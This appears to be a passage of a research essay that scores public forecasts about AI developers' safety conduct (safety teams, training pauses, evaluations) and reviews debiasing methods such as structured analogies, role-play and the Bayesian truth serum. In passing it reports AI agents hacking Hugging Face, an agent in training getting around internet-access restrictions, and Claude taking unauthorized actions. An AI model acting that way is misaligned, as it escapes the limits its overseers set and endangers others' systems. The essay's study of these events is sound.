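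Events soon cast doubt on Anthropic's comparison of itself with OpenAI. After OpenAI announced a training pause in August 2026, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. It had also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported.

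When Anthropic contrasted itself with OpenAI in August, it was right that OpenAI had a problem but too confident that Anthropic didn't have a similar one. The Cornell students similarly misjudged their own generosity more than their peers'. An outsider who saw only the contrast might have attributed it to distrust of OpenAI. This is only one case, and a company's statement to journalists may not match what its staff privately expect.

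### A leading developer without a safety team

Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, publishes forecasts with probabilities. These show how outsiders expect developers to behave, but not whether developers' staff project their own motives onto rivals.

Metaculus users gave separate probabilities for 2026, 2030 and 2036 in *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team*. The forecast for 2026 was 50% in an undated copy of the question, probably the earliest. It was 64% by September 2025, according to a figure Metaculus displayed beside jleibowich and will_aldred's *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (2023). The question resolved Yes for 2026, according to a list Metaculus published in June 2026.

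| Copy | Forecasters | 2026 | 2030 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Not shown | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| September 2025 | 35 | 64% | 37% | 20% |
| June 2026 | 41 | Resolved Yes | 28% | 20% |

The September forecast of 64% has a Brier score of (0.64 − 1)² = 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the earlier forecast of 50%. Forecasters had therefore moved in the right direction, though they still gave a 36% chance that every leading developer would have a team.

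The list doesn't name the developer that caused the question to resolve Yes. xAI is the most likely candidate. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led its research and safety efforts, announced in February 2026 that he was leaving, according to Fortune (2026). CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that a source told The Verge, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." This evidence is weak because a team can continue after its leader leaves, and the quote comes second-hand from an unnamed person. Another developer might also have qualified, depending on which ones Metaculus counted as leading.

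Whatever happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team can't have been the reason for the result. Metaculus was already showing that result in June, and the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) dates from August.

The developer's identity matters because the forecast was about whether at least one company would have no team. If there were five leading developers, each with an independent chance of only about 18% of having no team, the combined forecast would be 64%. A forecaster could also have reached 64% by suspecting xAI alone. The forecast may therefore have reflected mild doubts about every company or strong doubts about one, and only the second would have been useful to a developer deciding how far to trust OpenAI.

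Forecasters also seem to have expected the problem to become less common. In June 2026, after the question had resolved Yes, they put only a 28% chance on a leading developer having no safety team in 2030. They may have expected new laws, or expected the least careful companies to drop out of the leading group. Either way, they were not simply pessimistic about developers.

### Pauses in training

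Metaculus also asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was "pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons". An early copy of Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* gives a probability of 4%, from 81 forecasters. The probability had fallen to 0.3% by September 2025, with 117 forecasters, and was 0.1% in October, with 129. Metaculus displayed the October figure beside jleibowich and will_aldred's *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (2023).

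None of the three companies seems to have announced such a pause in time, so the question presumably resolved No. The 4% forecast would then score 0.0016 and the 0.1% forecast 0.000001. The second score is nearly perfect but doesn't show much skill, because fewer than three months remained and nobody had announced a pause.

Forecasters were similarly doubtful about cooperation. In mid-2025, 58 people put a 10% chance on three or more frontier developers jointly committing to constrain their systems' capabilities before 2026, according to Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023). By November, the Metaculus forecast had fallen to 0.5%, and the question resolved No. The two forecasts' Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.000025.

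In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. The pause came more than seven months too late to affect the Metaculus question, which leaves open whether it would otherwise have counted.

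*Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold, counted a pause only if a company announced it for all training runs above a certain size and cited safety reasons. The pause could be any length, so two weeks would have been enough. OpenAI's announcement cited safety, and holding back the largest runs while smaller ones continued also looks like a pause on runs above a certain size.

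The word "all" makes the question hard to judge. The paused runs were for reinforcement learning, which usually follows training on an enormous quantity of text. That earlier training can also use a great deal of computing power, and if OpenAI was still doing it on the same scale, it hadn't paused all its large runs. A strict judge would probably have answered No unless OpenAI confirmed that it had stopped every run above some size, while a lenient one might have answered Yes.

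The September pause is a stronger case for answering Yes. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. This pause was broader than the August one, but OpenAI defined it by capability and tool use instead of size. If "with tool-use" also applied to training, large runs in which the model used no tools could have continued. The judge would have had to ask OpenAI about those runs before answering Yes.

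If the question had stayed open for another year and resolved Yes, the 4% forecast would have scored 0.92 instead of 0.0016. The forecasters might have been right to expect no pause in 2025 and still have had a poor idea of what would make a developer stop.

Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were a direct result of the employees' letter. The accidents are a simpler explanation, since each company had just found its own models doing things it hadn't authorised. A forecaster who attributed the pauses to the accidents would expect another pause after the next serious accident, while one who credited the letter might expect a pause even without an accident.

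### A broader bet on a pause

Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on future events for real money, offered a contract with a much looser rule. The contract, set out in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, would pay out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind paused development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The deadline was 1 January 2027.

ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) shows a market price that implied a 10% chance of such a pause on 3 June 2026. Another copy of the market from that month, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, shows 13%. Trading volume was only $4 in the day before ClearMarket's snapshot.

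OpenAI's August pause seems to meet this rule easily, provided The New York Times, which Kalshi uses to verify the outcome, reported that the pause was for safety reasons. Anthropic's might too. If Kalshi settles the contract as Yes, the 10% price will have a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% guess. Traders would then have underestimated developers' caution.

However, the price may not have reflected only how cautious traders expected developers to be. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* quotes a Kalshi user called quinz, who wrote in January 2026 that the question was "so weird" because companies routinely pause development and delay releases over safety concerns. If quinz was right, the event had already happened several times by an ordinary reading of the question, and traders who left the price near 10% were betting that Kalshi wouldn't count those cases.

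### Outside evaluation and computing power

In March 2024, Metaculus opened a question on whether each of 17 developers would have its models evaluated for dangerous behaviour before 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the list, presumably because outsiders had already tested their models. An undated copy of the question page, Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024), has much higher forecasts than a copy from October 2025, when 95 people had taken part.

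| Developer | Undated copy | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 4% |
| Meta | 14% | Not shown |
| xAI | 11% | 3% |
| Mistral | 6% | Not shown |
| DeepSeek | 4.5% | Not shown |
| Alibaba | 4% | Not shown |

If no qualifying event had happened yet, the shorter time remaining was enough reason to lower the forecasts, so the fall doesn't show that forecasters came to trust these companies less. The low figures could also reflect a strict definition of what counted as an evaluation.

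These probabilities were published without results, so they can't be scored. The October forecast would score 0.64 if Google DeepMind's question resolved Yes and 0.04 if it resolved No. A researcher with all 17 results could check more directly whether the forecasts were biased. The probabilities in the undated copy add up to about 1.6, so forecasters expected one or two of the 17 developers to qualify. If five did, the forecasters were too pessimistic on average, even if they were right about Google DeepMind.

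Forecasts for the end of the decade are still gloomy. In October 2025, 49 people gave a 60% chance that some frontier model would come out in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of its dangerous capabilities (sandman, 2025, *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*). By June 2026, 63 people gave it a 75% chance, as shown beside Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*. Forecasters gave only an 11% chance that every frontier developer would be collaborating with another on safety research at the start of 2030. All these forecasts were made before the evaluators joined Anthropic in October.

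In December 2024, eight people answered Metaculus' *Will all frontier labs dedicate at least 10% of compute to alignment/safety*, forecasting whether every frontier developer would give at least that share of its computing power to alignment or safety in 2029. Their median forecast was 46%. If there were five developers with independent chances, each would need about an 86% chance of doing so. The chances surely aren't independent, since a law could bind all five at once, but 46% is still surprisingly high given the account of OpenAI turning down its own safety team's requests for chips.

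The eight forecasters also guessed what the crowd's median would be. Their median guess was 60%, which overestimated the crowd's optimism by 14 points. This is a direct measurement of people misjudging each other's expectations about safety, which is rare in this subject. But with only eight people, one or two different answers could have changed the result a lot.

It may be hard to agree in 2029 on whether a developer has reached 10%. OpenAI's new safety monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitoring counts as safety work, OpenAI would reach the threshold through monitoring alone if it monitored model use that took up half of its total computing power. OpenAI hasn't said what share it monitors.

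### The cues forecasters used

A few written reasons suggest what forecasters pay attention to. In July 2026, 96 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* put the probability at 10% that one of these chief executives would publicly commit to specific limits before 2027. The "key factors" Metaculus listed were that prominent incidents might prompt commitments, that companies had little incentive to make them, and that the industry was pushing towards more autonomy.

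All three concern the companies' situation and don't depend on whether Altman is sincere or what the forecaster would do in his place, so they are closer to the argument from incentives than to projection or distrust. The factor about incidents was also worth noticing, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses did follow incidents. But a pause isn't a commitment to limit autonomy, and three short entries are not enough to establish how 96 people reached their answers.

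Other remarks were about wording. Like quinz, a background note on a similar Manifold market distinguished adding safety measures, which companies were doing, from pausing development, which according to the note had not happened. Forecasters who focus on wording may agree about how careful a company is but give different probabilities because they expect the market to be resolved differently.

Developers' own staff would be the most interesting people to ask, but Kalshi forbids employees of the companies in its pause contract to trade on it. This is a sensible rule against insider trading, and it means the price doesn't reflect how an Anthropic employee expects OpenAI to behave.

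### Which way the errors lean

A single yes-or-no question can't reveal a bias, because the outcome alone decides whether forecasters look too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Three of the Metaculus questions have both a dated probability and a known or nearly certain result. Stated in terms of the safer outcome, they look like this:

| Safer outcome | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
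| Every leading developer has a safety team in 2026 | 36% (September 2025) | No | 0.13 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic pauses all large training runs before 2026 | 2.5% (mid-2025) | Presumably not | 0.0006 |
| Three frontier developers jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 | 10% (mid-2025) | No | 0.01 |

The forecasts averaged about 16% and none of the outcomes happened, so they were about 16 points too optimistic on average. But even unbiased forecasters would more likely than not have looked too optimistic on these questions. If their probabilities had been exactly right and the questions independent, the chance that none of the outcomes would happen was 0.64 × 0.975 × 0.9, or about 56%.

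The lean also reverses if Kalshi's contract is added and settles as Yes. The average of the four forecasts would then be about 15%, and one outcome in four would have happened, so forecasters would have been 10 points too pessimistic. Kalshi's traders aren't the same people as Metaculus' forecasters, so combining them is questionable, but the conclusion is still weak if one thinly traded contract can overturn it.

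Suppose forecasters are too optimistic, giving safer outcomes an average probability of 50% when the true average is 40%. With *n* independent questions, the share of safer outcomes that happen will typically miss 40% by about 49/√*n* percentage points. For three questions that is 28 points, too large an error to detect the ten-point bias reliably. About 100 questions would reduce the error to 5 points, making the bias noticeable.

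Questions about AI developers are rarely independent. A serious accident in early 2025 could have led to both a training pause and a joint statement, reversing two of the results in the table. The forecasters aren't fully independent either. On the pause question, Metaculus showed newcomers the community's 4% forecast beside the slider where they entered their own, so the 81 forecasters probably held far fewer than 81 independent opinions.

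People also tend to write questions about dramatic events, such as a halt to all large training runs. These seldom happen, so a forecaster who gives them some chance will usually look too optimistic. The same forecaster would tend to look too pessimistic on questions about scandals.

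## Ways of questioning a forecaster that reduce bias

Too few questions about AI developers have been resolved to show whether forecasters trust developers too much or too little, so raising or lowering every forecast by ten points could make the errors worse. It seems safer to change the forecaster's task so that she relies less on her own company's example or on a stereotype of the rival.

Researchers have tested several ways of questioning forecasters to reduce bias. The forecasters were mostly students, with some game theorists, conflict specialists and naval postgraduates, and they predicted the outcomes of events such as a nurses' pay dispute. Nobody seems to have run such a test on forecasts of how much effort AI developers will put into safety, so the accuracy figures all come from other fields.

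### Showing forecasters what others chose

Krueger and Clement found that people give their own answer too much weight even after learning how someone else answered. Engelmann and Strobel found the opposite in *False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (2001). In each session, 16 people made simple choices, such as whether to take their payment right away or wait a month for 10% more. In half of the rounds, they then saw the choices of four others picked at random. They earned money for accurately estimating the choices of the remaining eleven. In all five sessions, people gave their own choice less weight than the choices they saw.

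Outside a laboratory, this kind of information seldom comes as a neat list. Engelmann and Strobel (2012), in *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly*, therefore tested what happens when people have to work it out. They put 128 students at the University of Bonn into anonymous groups of four and gave each student €10. Each student could choose to hold a lottery, which took €2 from everyone in the group and paid €10 to one of the four at random. If a group held *L* lotteries and a student won *W* of them, she ended up with

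10 − 2*L* + 10*W* euros.

Winning adds exactly €10, which doesn't change the last digit of a student's total, so students could work out the number of lotteries from that digit. A student who ended up with €16 could tell that there had been two lotteries in her group. If she had chosen one herself, exactly one other person had too.

Everyone then estimated how many of the 12 students in the other groups had chosen a lottery, and an exactly correct answer earned €15. Some students learned how many lotteries their group had held, while others learned only their own payoff. An earlier version of the paper gives the results by group. The gaps in the table are averages over the groups whose members had made different choices.

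| | Told the number of lotteries | Told only their payoff |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher the estimates were among students who chose a lottery | −1.5 | +3.7 |
| Groups in which they gave higher estimates | 1 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Exactly correct estimates | 6 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| Average error | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Both versions gave students the same information, but the bias appeared only when they had to work it out. Most of the students who had to do this apparently didn't realise that their payoff was a clue. They spent less time on their estimates than the students who knew the number of lotteries. Eleven mentioned using that number, and ten of them had worked it out correctly.

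As the last two rows show, removing the bias didn't make the estimates more accurate, probably because students relied too heavily on a sample of four. Students in groups where all four members had chosen a lottery estimated on average that nearly 11 of the other 12 students had too. The uniform prior used earlier would give 10, and only 61% of students in the whole experiment chose a lottery. But wildly wrong estimates were less common among students who knew the number.

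In a third version, students guessed how many others in their group had chosen a lottery, learned the answer, and then estimated the number in the other groups. All 21 students whose first guess was wrong adjusted in the right direction. Engelmann and Strobel note that this is partly to be expected when guesses are extreme, but it also held among students who had all made the same middling guess. So a researcher can probably record a forecaster's first answer without making her stick to it.

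An Anthropic employee who wants to know how many developers run a certain test might have to search through half a dozen technical reports. If she is like the students in Bonn, she will probably base her estimate on what Anthropic does instead. The researcher should do the search and give her the results for all the leading developers, because a list of those recently in the news would over-represent companies that had just had an accident.

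### Paying for accuracy

Payment doesn't seem to be enough to remove the bias. The Bonn students who knew only their own payoff could win €15, more than they had started with, and still projected. The participants who watched videos of strangers deciding whether to share money were also pessimistic even when paid. Engelmann and Strobel mention a survey experiment by Heijden and colleagues in which payment and arguments about the topic together reduced the gap between the estimates of people who had made different choices. However, estimates in that experiment became less accurate when people were paid for them.

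Paying forecasters may work better if it gives them a reason to look for information and they know where to look. A researcher can't check forecasts of a rival's computing budget, so she would have to pay people based on how their answers compare with other people's.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Asking a forecaster for the base rate before her forecast makes her consider other companies' records before this rival's character. This could reduce both projection and distrust, if the past cases are a fair sample.

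*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team on a decision-making course for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long the team would need to prepare its proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of such teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The man had known about the other teams when he made his first estimate but hadn't used that knowledge.

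Some experimental evidence also supports asking forecasters to consider similar past cases and base rates. In a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who had first recalled similar assignments were twice as likely to finish before the time they had predicted. In a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by about 6% to 11%. The training covered base rates and several other techniques, so the improvement can't be attributed to base rates alone.

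Buehler and colleagues' participants were too optimistic about themselves, so an employee should look up a base rate for her own company as well as for its rivals.

Forecasters have few past cases to count when predicting what AI developers will do. To estimate how likely a developer is to keep its next promise about resources for safety or access for outsiders, a forecaster might start with three earlier promises. OpenAI reportedly broke its promise of computing power for its Superalignment team, Anthropic largely kept its promise of employee-like access for evaluators, and OpenAI partly kept its own promise of such access. Under a uniform prior, her estimate should be 40% if she counts the partly kept promise as broken and 60% if she counts it as kept.

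More cases would help, but a list from memory would probably contain too many scandals. She should first list every dated promise, then find out what happened to each.

### Structured analogies

People often forecast by analogy, but they tend to stop at the first analogy that fits what they already think. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on the example of Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Critics said Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996, a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

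Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure meant to prevent this. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, not the Armstrong of the race model.) An administrator describes the situation and its possible outcomes and recruits experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as she can, notes how each resembles and differs from the situation, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes. The administrator then uses the outcome of the most similar case as that expert's forecast. Because the expert doesn't make the final prediction, her feelings about the people involved have less room to affect it.

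Experts forecast eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, by choosing from three to six possible outcomes for each. Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, and those using structured analogies were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Discussing the problem with others didn't help.

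Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the two methods at random. Experts who received the analogies questionnaire but couldn't think of any analogies were counted in the comparison group, where they made 44 of the 106 forecasts. They did slightly better than the rest of that group, so moving them didn't make the analogies method look better. But the experts who completed the longer analogies questionnaire may have been more diligent or better informed. The 60% figure is even harder to attribute to the method, since someone with direct experience of a similar conflict might have forecast well anyway.

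Suppose a forecaster is predicting whether AI developers will still give outside evaluators good access in three years. She might list the safety schemes in the chemical and nuclear industries, which Askell and colleagues compared. If she rates the chemical scheme 7 for similarity and the nuclear scheme 4, because AI has no regulator as powerful as the nuclear industry's, the procedure takes the outcome of the chemical scheme, the weaker of the two, as her forecast. A forecaster who expected a strong AI regulator by then might reverse the ratings.

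Bias can still affect which cases come to mind. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may think first of tobacco companies, while someone who admires it may think of airlines. Asking for as many cases as possible should reduce this bias, but Green and Armstrong measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether it does.

### Acting out the conflict

In 1999, the New Zealand government split up its state electricity generator. To predict how the new companies would behave, Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its executives play those companies' managers in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because they were so different from what they had expected. A manager later told Kesten Green that the role-playing had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost."

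Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested whether this was more than luck. Each participant took on one role, such as a union negotiator or a hospital manager, before reading about the conflict. They then met in groups, with one person in each role, and acted out the dispute until they reached a decision or ran out of time. In the nurses' dispute, they wore name badges, held private discussions, and had to accept a mediator if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. Each group's decision was its forecast. Most participants were students who knew nothing about the dispute beforehand.

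Green compared forecasts from role-playing with those of game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, and those of students who read the same material and chose the most likely outcome without role-playing. Across six situations, the role-playing forecasts were right 64% of the time, the game theorists' 37% and the other students' 28%.

One situation had no second party to interact with. A drug company's board had to decide what to do about a dangerous product, and nobody represented the consumers. It was also the only one in which the game theorists beat the role-players, by 84% to 76%. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, left it out and added three new conflicts. Green and Armstrong used the same eight conflicts to test structured analogies, which allows a comparison (all figures are percentages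 of correct forecasts):

| Conflict | Random guess | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Experts' analogies | Students acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a gallery | 17 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Footballers threaten to strike | 25 | 13 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Manufacturer courts a supermarket | 33 | 15 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Hostile telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Steel company considers new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
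| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Two countries dispute a river | 33 | 51 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

Combining the role-plays improved accuracy further. The groups' most common decision matched the actual decision in seven of the eight conflicts, all except the artists' protest, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in only three.

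Role-playing takes more people but needn't cost much more. Green estimated that ten role-plays with six students each would cost about as much as ten forecasts by game theorists, or roughly 50 hours of an expert's time. Writing the description of the conflict would take 40 of those hours.

### Imagining the other side

A much easier option is for the forecaster to imagine herself in the other side's position, as people in conflicts are often advised to do. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested this on nine conflicts, with 27 naval postgraduates as experts and 103 business students as novices. In the paper's 2009 version, the experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for random guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

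An Anthropic employee who imagines herself running OpenAI has to think of everyone's reactions herself. She may picture OpenAI's leaders deciding to cut a test and forget that the head of safety could threaten to resign, or that a large customer could ask to see the results. In a role-play, somebody has the job of making that threat, and the others have to respond. This explanation is plausible and fits Green's view that realism makes role-playing accurate, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

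Experts' confidence is also a poor guide to which of their forecasts to believe. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release about related work by Green and Armstrong, reports that experts were right in 28% of their 68 high-confidence forecasts and 41% of their 35 low-confidence ones. These samples are small, so the high-confidence forecasts may not be less accurate in general, but there is no sign that they are more accurate.

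### What eight conflicts can show

Role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 2⁸, or about 0.4%. This is fairly strong evidence that role-playing was better for conflicts like these, but eight is a small sample. The 105 role-plays don't count as 105 separate tests, because ten groups that act out the same pay dispute from the same description are likely to make similar mistakes.

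Green acknowledges that he can't show the conflicts are representative, and that he may have favoured ones that are hard to analyse with game theory, since he chose conflicts with readily available information. Researchers also wrote most of the lists of possible outcomes after the conflicts had ended. Someone who knows how a strike ended might mention the details that led to that outcome. This would help every method somewhat, but it could help role-players most if the details suggested how to behave.

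The comparison with game theorists may also be unfair to game theory. Green contacted 558 people, and the 21 who sent him forecasts spent about 40 minutes on each situation. Many of their explanations showed little sign that they had applied game theory. Eight of those who declined said their speciality didn't suit the problems. The result is better evidence against asking a busy expert for a quick opinion than against using careful models like those of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

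The research also comes mainly from Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who recommend the methods they tested. They report their data in detail, but independent researchers should repeat the comparison with conflicts whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

Role-playing might suit AI developers' decisions less well. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) describes role-playing as most effective when two conflicting parties respond to large changes. A safety team's request for more chips fits this description fairly well if managers have to choose between it and a product launch. A company's total safety spending for the year fits badly because it results from hundreds of decisions, most of which never lead to a conflict.

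### Asking the rival

Imagining another person's view doesn't seem to work much better outside conflicts. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments in which people predicted things like a stranger's emotions, whether someone was lying, or what their spouse would enjoy. Taking the other person's perspective didn't consistently improve accuracy, and if anything made people slightly less accurate overall, though most people expected it to help. As in Bonn, people became less biased without becoming more accurate. They relied less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no better.

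In the last experiment, people did predict better after talking to the other person about the subject. The conversation gave them new information, while perspective taking had drawn only on what they already believed.

The participants had no particular reason to deceive each other, but rival AI developers might. OpenAI might want Anthropic to think that it is spending heavily on safety, since a reassured competitor has less reason to rush. It might also refuse to answer an innocent question because the answer would reveal when its next model is coming. Asking is still worthwhile, but only if a careless company would find the question hard to answer well.

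Almost any company would say yes if asked whether its safety team can stop a release, so it would be better to ask which releases the team delayed last year, for how long, and whether an outside evaluator may check the records. Suppose the forecaster thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be careful or careless. She expects a good, checkable answer 60% of the time from a careful company, which confidentiality might keep from answering, and 15% of the time from a careless one. A good answer should raise her probability that OpenAI is careful from 50% to 80%, and the lack of one should lower it to 32%.

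She should write these numbers down before she asks. Her two possible estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, must average to her current 50%. She gives a good answer a 37.5% chance, and 0.375 × 80% + 0.625 × 32% = 50%. If she would trust OpenAI less whatever it said, because she would see an impressive answer as public relations and a refusal as a sign of guilt, then she has decided in advance to distrust it.

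Answers about the past are usually more reliable than answers about intentions, since a company can sincerely intend to keep a safeguard and then drop it under pressure. The forecaster can include a question whose answer she already knows, to see whether OpenAI answers it honestly. Former employees may speak more freely, although people who left in anger aren't a fair sample. Competitors who discuss release plans with each other could attract antitrust scrutiny. An evaluator that works with both companies, as METR does, could ask each the same question and publish only what both agree to release.

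### Role-play exercises about AI

People have role-played the competition between AI developers for years, usually to teach or to explore what might happen. In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers in Britain and the United States, teams play AI companies and governments over several rounds. They decide what to research and how much to invest in safety, and they can negotiate, spy on each other or break agreements. Facilitators determine the results, partly with dice.

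Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) described lessons from 43 of these games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Races between the teams tended to be destabilising, and players often made international agreements that proved fragile. These are the facilitators' observations, and nobody seems to have compared the players' decisions with what real developers later did. The AI Futures Project, a research group, used about 25 similar exercises to prepare its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Checking the scenario's predictions wouldn't show whether the role-playing helped, because the group also relied on trends and expert feedback.

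Games like these would be hard to score as they stand. They cover many years, and the designers' assumptions about how fast AI improves and how much safety costs affect what the players do. Players who know that the game is about catastrophe may also act more cautiously, or more dramatically, than executives do in their ordinary work.

A version for forecasting would follow Green's procedure and cover one decision due within months. The researcher could ask whether OpenAI will let at least one of its assessors talk to any employee without the company's involvement by June 2027. She would write the possible outcomes before anyone knows the answer. In each group, one person would play the head of safety, another a company lawyer worried about the California lawsuit, and others Apollo Research and the managers who want to protect trade secrets. If three of ten groups allowed the access, the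 forecast would be 30%. She would need to repeat this for many decisions to find out whether outcomes that 30% of groups reach happen about 30% of the time.

She should recruit players from outside the companies. Anthropic staff playing OpenAI's executives could easily act out their stereotype of OpenAI and then treat the result as confirmation of it.

### Rewriting a question about safety spending

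Suppose a researcher plans to ask staff at several developers, "Will OpenAI cut its safety spending in 2027 to keep up with its rivals?" The wording suggests that they should expect a cut and supplies a selfish motive for it. A forecaster who expected a cut because monitoring was getting cheaper wouldn't know whether to answer yes or no. The question also leaves "safety spending" undefined, and nobody outside OpenAI could check the answer.

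She could ask for a series of answers instead:

| Step | What to ask or show | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What share of OpenAI's computing power went to alignment research in 2026, and what share will in 2027? What about tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring of models in use?" | People can no longer disagree just because they count different things as safety. They can predict a rise as easily as a cut, and the question doesn't suggest a motive. |
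| 2 | Show what each leading developer has disclosed about these shares, including those that have disclosed nothing. "Would you change your estimates?" | Forecasters tend to ignore information they have to dig out. Keeping both sets of estimates shows what the information changed. |
| 3 | "Leading developers made these dated promises about safety resources. How many did they keep?" Then show the answer. | The base rate directs attention to conduct and away from character. The researcher lists the promises before looking up what happened, so that scandals don't determine the list. |
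| 4 | "List as many similar cases as you can, from any industry. Rate how similar each one is, and say how it ended." | This discourages people from stopping at the first case that supports their view. |
| 5 | "How likely is OpenAI to publish, during 2027, how much computing power its monitoring uses compared with the model use it monitors? If it does, how likely is the figure to be at least 15%?" | Outsiders can settle both parts if OpenAI publishes. The 2026 figure was about 20%, so 15% allows for some savings. |
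| 6 | "What shares does your own company give to the items in step 1?" | The researcher needs this to measure projection. It comes last so that it doesn't remind people of their own company before they forecast. |

Employees might not know the answer to the last question, or might not be allowed to give it. A third party could collect the answers in broad bands, such as 5% to 10%, and tell the researcher only how the answers relate to the forecasts. If the forecast were important enough to justify the cost, she could also have groups act out a dispute over the monitoring budget and show forecasters the results before step 5.

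Step 5 has two parts because secrecy and carelessness are easy to confuse. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance that OpenAI will publish a figure and, if it does, an 80% chance that the figure will be at least 15%. Another answers 80% and 30%. The first expects OpenAI to say little but keep most of its monitoring, while the second expects it to disclose a large cut. Both give a 24% chance that OpenAI will publish a figure of at least 15%, so if the researcher had asked only about that, they would have seemed to agree.

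## Scoring and combining forecasts when the truth stays hidden

If OpenAI never publishes how much computing power it gives to safety, a researcher can't pay forecasters of that figure for accuracy or give more weight to those with good records. She could compare their answers with each other instead, but if she paid people for agreeing with the majority, an Anthropic employee who had learned something reassuring about OpenAI would lose money by saying so when everyone else was suspicious. Researchers have devised three better methods, all of which involve predicting what other people will say. They have tested these methods on subjects like trivia, artworks and Covid policy, so using them for AI developers' safety effort is an extrapolation.

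### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed the first method in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. As Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, an answer then scores

ln(share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

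The geometric mean of *n* predictions is the *n*th root of their product. An answer's score is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted and negative if it is less common.

People also earn a score for their predictions. On a yes-or-no question, if a share *x* says yes and someone predicted *y*, her prediction scores

*x* ln(*y*/*x*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *y*)/(1 − *x*)).

This is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. When the two scores count equally, the survey is a zero-sum contest.

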